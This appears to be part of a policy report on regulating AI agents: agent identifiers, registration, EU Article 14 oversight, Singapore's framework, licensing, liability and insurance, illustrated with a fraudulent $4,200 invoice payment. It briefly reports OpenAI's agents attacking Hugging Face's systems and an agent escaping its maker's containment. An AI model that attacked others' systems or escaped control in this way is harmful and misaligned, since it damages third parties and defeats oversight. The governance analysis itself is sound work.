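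None of the three bills can realistically pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Unfinished bills expire then, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control the committees and the schedule in the next Congress, but most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto whatever passes. In September he called the idea of AI taking over the world a "HOAX". Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses, and Maloy is the only Republican so far to have sponsored or cosponsored any of the three.

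## Regulatory options that attach to agents and those who run them

Even under the SAFE AI Act, the firm that runs an agent would still set most of the agent's permissions. A government could instead regulate that firm, or the terms on which banks, websites and other services deal with its agent. It could make agents identify themselves, require people to oversee them, license the riskiest actions, or settle in advance who pays for damage. Most of these options are still proposals, drafts or voluntary advice.

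### Identifying an agent

When an agent causes harm, the victim may not know whose it was. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its systems five days before OpenAI said publicly that its agents were responsible.

In *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues proposed giving an identifier to each running copy of an AI system. Identifying only the model would not be enough, because thousands of firms may use the same one. Each identifier would come with information about that copy, such as system documentation and a record of earlier incidents.

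For the invoice agent, it could work like this:

1. An issuer, perhaps the firm's bank, checks who the firm is and gives its agent an identifier tied to the firm's legal identity.
2. The agent's software sends the identifier with every payment request, along with a cryptographic proof that the identifier belongs to it.
3. The bank checks the proof and stores the identifier with the payment.
4. If someone disputes the payment, the bank looks up the identifier and finds the firm.

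*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) also proposes that the firm name a person accountable for each agent. This addresses a problem that Joshi and colleagues describe in financial firms, where one team owns the model, another owns the computers and a third owns the rules. No team can work out who authorised an agent's decision when someone challenges it.

An identifier could also help stop an agent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) compares the identifier to the number an operating system gives each running program, which lets the system restrict one program and leave the rest alone. A bank could block one misbehaving agent without closing the account of the firm that runs it.

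Many agents use a person's login, which NIST warned against in *Back to the Future* in August. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and permissions, bound to the person or system operating it. Companies can already do much of this internally with existing standards for logins and access. This is harder with agents that consumers run, because a shop has little control over how its customers' agents identify themselves. NIST expects people to keep sharing passwords unless the secure method is also easy.

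The best objection to identifiers is that the most dangerous agents won't carry them. Attackers can steal identifiers, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* doubts that a government could extend the scheme to all software, since ordinary programs have no identifiers. An attacker could therefore pass off an agent as an ordinary program. OpenAI's agents would probably not have attached a valid identifier while breaking into Hugging Face. The scheme works best where a service can refuse anyone without an identifier, as a bank can. Operators of public websites have less reason to do so because they want visitors.

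Identifiers also affect privacy. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes recent debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, and asks what identification means for the people agents act for. If someone's shopping agent used the same identifier at a pharmacy and a bookshop, the shops could combine their records of that person. The issuer could supply a different identifier for each shop and reveal the connection only to an investigator, but it would then hold a very sensitive list of which identifiers belong together.

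### The AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to develop standards for how agents identify themselves, stay secure and work with other systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). The initiative's early work was mostly consultation. The law firm Pillsbury describes sessions for people in finance, health care and education, meant to inform later standards.

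NIST's cybersecurity centre has a separate project on agent identity. In its concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (NIST, 2026), the centre asked basic questions, such as how AI agents differ from other software agents, and received more than 600 formal responses. It then published the August advice and, in October, a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). But the project to demonstrate agent identification in practice was still only planned in November, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026).

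Responsibility after an incident is also unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists clarifying the responsibilities of developers, operators and users as future work. Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said in August that the government had no unified system for identifying its own AI agents across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

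A legislature that wanted to require agent identifiers now would therefore have to rely on general standards for logins and access. Ten months is a short time to write a technical standard, so the delay is weak evidence that identifiers won't work but a better reason to avoid an early legal deadline.

### Registering agents

A government could go further and require operators to register their agents in an official database. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, by Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, examines whether registration, licensing, auditing and disclosure are feasible for AI. It mainly discusses models, but many of its objections apply to agents.

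Registration is useful only if the law can pick out the systems that matter. A model below the registration threshold may cross it later, because users can add tools or find better ways to instruct it. A broad rule would avoid that problem but could overwhelm the regulator. Hugging Face's public library already held more than 120,000 models when Guha and colleagues wrote. Enforcement is also difficult. Guha and colleagues cite a study in which almost 55% of sampled clinical trials had broken federal reporting rules. Late reports could bring fines of thousands of dollars a day, but officials had avoided imposing penalties.

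Registering each agent would require even more entries. If the invoice firm started a new agent for each bill and shut it down afterwards, it would have to register 10,000 agents a year, and nearly all of them would be shut down before an official could read their entries. Registering the firm once and requiring it to keep its own list of agents would be much more practical.

Guha and colleagues see benefits in registration. A register can give each system a common name, which helps a regulator tell whether two incident reports concern the same one. They also cite evidence that hedge funds misreported less once they had to register. These benefits would better justify registering operators in a few dangerous fields than registering every agent.

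### Human oversight in European law

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires human oversight only for "high-risk" systems, which the Act defines mostly by their use. The Act lists eight areas, including employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, and also covers AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be covered, but an agent that pays a company's bills would not, nor would the agents that attacked Hugging Face.

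Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the company that supplies a high-risk system must design it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it. Under Article 26, the operator must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that year postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. No regulator has yet had to decide what Article 14 requires for an agent.

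*Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that a firm must be able to demonstrate oversight of each action an agent takes. For example, an agent with permission to read, export and delete data could combine these steps to take a firm's data and destroy the original. The post proposes a program that would allow or refuse each consequential action, or refer it to a person, and record the reason. The program would also estimate how uncertain its risk scores are. An action with a score of 0.4 might need a person's review if the true risk could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.85, but not if the range were 0.35 to 0.45.

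In the comments, Remy Wehrung objected that the firm should first have to justify granting those three permissions together. Wehrung also warned against supervising everything, since nobody regulates banks by reviewing every employee's keystrokes. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defended the post and promoted an open-source tool for the purpose, replied that banks do score every transaction and send only a small share to a person. Sirkkavaara added that nobody can check a firm's reasons for granting permissions without seeing what the agent did with them. They eventually agreed that firms need both a justification for the permissions and evidence of how the agent used them.

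The post overstates what the law requires. Article 14 requires oversight suited to a system's risks, autonomy and setting, and Article 12 requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, but neither requires a firm to have a person or program approve or reject every action. The one such rule in Article 14 requires, with limited exceptions, that two people confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before the operator acts on it. European legislators did not extend that rule to other systems. Still, keeping a record of each action may be a firm's easiest way to prove that its overseers could have intervened.

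The main practical objection to required oversight is approval fatigue, since a law can require a person to review an agent's requests without ensuring that the person reads them. NIST compares the danger to a login attack in which criminals send a user repeated approval requests until the user accepts one. It mentions that having a person approve an agent's "flight plan" before the work begins might help. This fits Anthropic's finding that users of its programming agent reject plans far more often than individual permission prompts.

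### Singapore's framework

Singapore's government published its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework recommends that organisations limit an agent's risks before deployment, make particular people accountable, use technical controls, and help users understand their own responsibilities. It recommends that firms choose points at which an agent must stop for approval, such as before irreversible actions like payments. It also recommends checking that human reviewers remain effective, which partly addresses approval fatigue.

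The framework covers agents in any field, so unlike Article 14, it applies to the invoice agent. It is also available now, while Europe's rule is a year or more away. But it is voluntary, so a careless firm can ignore it without being fined.

The framework could acquire some legal force indirectly. Singapore holds organisations responsible for their agents under existing law, and a court deciding whether a firm took reasonable care could compare its conduct with the framework. That would give firms a reason to follow it, though probably a weak one until a court makes that comparison.

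### Licences for high-risk actions

A firm could need a licence for some of the actions it lets an agent take, just as a pilot needs a licence even to fly a certified aircraft. Any firm could let its agent read invoices and draft payments, but only a licensed firm could let its agent send large sums or alter medical records without approval. A bank would check the licence before giving the agent access. Feng and colleagues' proposed autonomy certificates are similar, but they certify the agent rather than its operator.

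Banking regulators have come closest to setting official permission levels. Joshi and colleagues note that in April 2026, three US agencies left generative and agentic AI out of their guidance on the risks of banks' models but held each bank responsible for governing such systems. One of the three, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, has since filled part of the gap by giving its examiners a framework for judging banks' use of AI, including in payments (OCC 2026). The framework discusses when a person should be involved and sorts agents into tiers by risk.

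The tiers are illustrative, and nobody needs a licence to move an agent from one to another. The framework also concerns AI that banks use themselves, so the invoice firm's agent falls outside it even though its payments go through a bank.

Guha and colleagues doubt that licensing AI is feasible, partly because FDA-style approval would be hard to apply to it. A general-purpose model has no single use to test, and developers keep updating it, so a regulator would have to decide which updates require a new application. The regulator would also need experts to approve and revoke licences and to watch for violations.

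For an agent that only pays invoices, updates are the bigger problem with licensing the agent itself. A firm that adjusted its agent's instructions every week could have to apply for a new license 52 times a year. Licensing the firm to make a type of payment would avoid most of those applications, because the firm would have to maintain payment caps and records whichever model it used.

Licensing a narrow use of AI is feasible in at least one field, medicine, where the FDA had approved more than 500 devices that use AI by October 2022. Guha and colleagues take this as a reason to build on existing agencies' expertise rather than create a single new agency for all AI. Under that approach, banking regulators would decide which payments need a licence, and health regulators would do the same for medical records.

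Someone would have to audit the licensed firms. Guha and colleagues observe that no US agency has the resources or position to audit AI, and they suggest that the government oversee private auditors. Private certification has already started. One standard, AIUC-1, requires firms to "prevent unauthorized AI agent actions", but Joshi and colleagues point out that such standards don't specify how. Still, a control is often easier to audit than a model. An auditor can check a $10,000 payment cap by attempting a payment of $10,001, whereas finding a model's rare failures may take thousands of runs. Deciding whether the cap is sensible still takes judgement.

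### Who pays

A firm whose agent makes a wrong payment will often bear the loss. Under American law, a bank can usually treat the payment as the firm's own order if it followed a commercially reasonable security procedure that the firm had agreed to. The firm can try to recover the money from any fraudster involved or from the company that sold it the agent. Software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. Under such a limit, a firm paying $100 a month for the agent could recover at most $1,200 of a $4,200 loss from the seller.

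Product liability is stricter but covers less. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and it counts software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume part of this if technical complexity makes it too difficult to prove. Only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury, damage to private property or the loss of private data, so the firm could not use the directive to recover its $4,200.

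Under the directive, manufacturers have a defence if the defect probably did not exist when they put the product on the market. They lose this defence for software if the defect comes from an update, or from a missing safety update, while they still control the product. A developer that hosts a model therefore remains responsible for its own later changes. If another company substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control and puts it on the market, that company can become liable as the manufacturer.

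Gianmarco Gori raises a separate worry about products that escape against the maker's will. A manufacturer is not liable for a product it never placed on the market, and that defence fits OpenAI's research model. The defence makes sense for a company whose product was stolen from a locked warehouse, but much less for one whose own poor containment let an agent out. A legislature could limit the defence to companies that prove they took reasonable precautions.

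Europe has no general AI liability law to fill these gaps. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025, so claims outside product liability depend mostly on national law.

Even a clear liability rule does little for a victim if the operator has no money. A government could require operators of risky agents to carry insurance, as most countries do for drivers. The insurer would pay the victim and could require a payment cap or an AIUC-1 certificate as a condition of cover. These conditions might prevent more harm than the liability rule itself, because the insurer would check the controls before anything went wrong.

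The insurance is hard to price because nobody has a reliable rate of harm for released agents, and firms that use the same model can suffer the same fault at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a $4,200 claim in a year. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 a year, costing $420,000 in total, and will rarely see more than 130. But if one faulty update causes a wrong payment at half of the firms, the insurer will owe $21 million on 5,000 claims.

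Some of the insurance industry is already limiting its coverage of AI. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, has offered them optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. If a government made insurance compulsory while few companies sold it, small operators might have to give up their agents.

### One wrong payment under each option

Suppose a fraudster sends the firm a $4,200 invoice in the paper supplier's name but with the fraudster's account number, and the agent pays it. The table shows how each option applies to that payment, then to an operator using a downloaded model.

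| Option | The wrong payment | A downloaded model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identifier | Goes through, with a record of which agent sent it | Works only with services that refuse unidentified agents |
| Register of operators | Goes through | Includes only operators that choose to comply |
| Article 14 | Goes through, because the agent is not a high-risk system | Applies only to high-risk uses |
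| Singapore's framework | Stops if the firm requires approval and the clerk notices the new account | Depends on the operator's cooperation |
| Payment licence enforced by the bank | Stops if the licence requires a check on new accounts | Works, because the bank controls the payment |
| Liability | Goes through, and the law decides who loses $4,200 | Works if the victim can find the operator and the operator can pay |
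| Compulsory insurance | Goes through unless the insurer required an effective check | Includes only operators that buy it |

An identifier adds little here because the bank already knows whose account the money came from. It would matter more if the agent had damaged a supplier's computer and the supplier did not know whose agent it was. Liability might have made the firm more careful beforehand, but the firm already had a reason to be careful because it stood to lose its own money.

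The options that could have stopped the payment all put an effective check between the agent's request and the transfer. Since October 2025, the law in the euro area has required banks to make one such check, comparing the payee's name with the account number and warning the payer if they do not match. The rule applies whichever model requests the transfer, but the payer can ignore the warning. A clerk who sees it might stop and phone the supplier, whereas if it goes to the agent, the firm has to make sure in advance that a mismatch blocks the payment.

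The fraudster may also be using an agent, running on a downloaded model, to write the forged invoices. The fraudster will not register, buy insurance or appoint an overseer, and can remove any identifier the developer built in. The fraudster is liable in theory, but the firm would have to find them first. The bank that received the $4,200 is probably the best place to start, because it had to check the account holder's identity before opening the account.
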